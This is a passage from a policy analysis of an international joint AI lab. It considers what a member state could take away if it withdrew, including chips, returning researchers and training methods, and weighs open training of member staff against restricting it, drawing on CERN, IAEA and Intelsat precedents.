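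The lab may be unable to recover its chips. Under the 2026 draft, half of the computing would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the other eight shared it equally, each would host about 6 per cent of the lab's computing. The draft suggests that the lab should carry out training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. If the lab's total computing were also three to ten times what the largest developer would have had without it, each country's 6 per cent would equal a fifth to three-fifths of that developer's computing. A kill switch could stop the lab's programs, but the state might still be able to use the chips for its own work unless the switch also disabled them permanently.

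A treaty could discourage early departures but could hardly prevent them. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding before they can withdraw. A state that left a joint AI lab after five years would owe two more years of contributions under the same rule. The rule would protect the lab's budget, but it would not stop researchers from resigning earlier.

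It is also uncertain whether all 40 would go home, since many foreign researchers in American atomic laboratories planned to stay. But limited information that GAO obtained on 23 IAEA fellows showed that 18 returned to their old jobs, where 16 were using their training. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because IAEA fellows had applied through their governments and often had a post waiting. Staff would therefore probably be more likely to go home from a joint lab that borrowed them from governments than from one that hired them directly.

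What the returning researchers could do would depend on their work at the lab and on whether their country had enough chips. The table assumes that all 40 had the same kind of job, to make the differences clear.

| What the 40 worked on | If the state has many advanced chips | If it has few |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Could make a national project safer, with little gain in speed | Could advise regulators and test other developers' models |
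| Running thousands of chips together | Could save much time on the first large training run | Little use until the state gets chips, and the skill would fade |
| Training methods for the newest model | Could save months, or nothing after a year's wait | Most of the advantage would disappear before they could use it |
| Choosing research projects | Could lead a national lab for years | Could teach, or look for methods that need less computing |

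A mixed group would probably be the most useful to a national project. DeepSeek's stable core team had 31 people, so 40 researchers with the right mix of skills could be enough to lead a serious developer, though not to staff all of it. Forty safety testers would help far less. A country with very few AI researchers of its own would gain the most in either case, because the returning group could also teach.

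The supply of chips gives the remaining members some influence over a departing state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that frontier AI depends on large, visible facilities and a regular supply of the latest chips. Forethought's draft makes the right to buy such chips a benefit of membership, so a departing state might lose it. But its existing chips would keep working, and Petropoulos and colleagues put their average lifespan at four years. A government that planned to leave could buy as many as possible first. It might also need fewer chips each year as training methods improved, and the returning researchers could help improve those methods.

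The state's promises about AI development could matter more than any of the staff rules. The 2026 draft would require members to get approval before training a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek-V3.2 took less than 0.5% of that, so the returning researchers could have trained a similar model at home without breaking the treaty. To exceed the limit without approval, a state would have to leave the treaty or violate it. The draft does not settle whether the limit would still bind a former member.

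The lab would have the most influence over these terms before the state joined. Once the lab had trained the state's people for five years, the other members would have much less to offer in exchange for new promises. A treaty agreed at the start could, for example, let a former member keep its share of the profits only while it respected the training limit and enforced its researchers' contracts. This would not bring back any knowledge, but the government would lose money if it broke the terms.

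### The case for open training and the case for restricting it

Open training gives states a reason to join. According to Forethought, European governments valued early Intelsat partly because it gave them access to the underlying technology. A member of a joint AI lab would have more reason to trust the lab's safety claims if the member's own experts had helped to test the models. Researchers who learned at the lab how to find dangerous behaviour in models could also use that skill at home, where companies and regulators would need it too.

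American officials made similar arguments for nuclear training. They told GAO that it exposed foreigners to American concerns about safety and the spread of weapons, created goodwill and helped persuade other countries to accept inspection. Some of this probably happened, but the officials were defending their own programme, and GAO had no measure of the benefits. The NPT also committed its members to the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, so other countries could have accused the United States of breaking its side of the agreement if it had restricted training too much.

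The same training helps a state that leaves. Intelsat's members could use its technical data freely, and in the 1970s and 1980s they and other countries set up competing domestic and regional satellite systems. Forethought does not show that the shared data made these rivals possible. More competition in telephone calls did little harm, but a rival AI project could be much more dangerous, especially if it copied the lab's methods and skipped its safety tests.

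Restricting training would reduce this danger but also make membership less valuable. A state that paid for the lab but could not learn from it would still depend on the other members, and might spend the money on its own project instead. Britain built its own bomb after the United States shut it out in 1946. Martinet and colleagues propose their partnership partly to keep mid-sized countries from depending on American or Chinese AI. If joining a lab made those countries dependent on its other members instead, they might prefer to build AI without it.

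Money could partly make up for the lost access. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues for encouraging investors from many countries to own shares in the companies that develop AGI. A country could then profit from the technology without sending anyone to learn how it works. This might satisfy a government that mainly wanted a share of the income, but it would not help one that feared losing access to the models in a crisis.

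The case for open training seems strongest for safety testing and general engineering, where a departing state would gain little that it could not learn elsewhere, and weakest for the newest methods of training AI models. A joint lab could share these methods with the rest of its staff after six months or a year, when rivals would probably have caught up anyway. Members would know that their researchers would eventually see the methods, while a state that left suddenly would take home mostly old ones. This would work only while the lab's lead stayed short, because if the lab were several years ahead, even its old methods would be worth taking.
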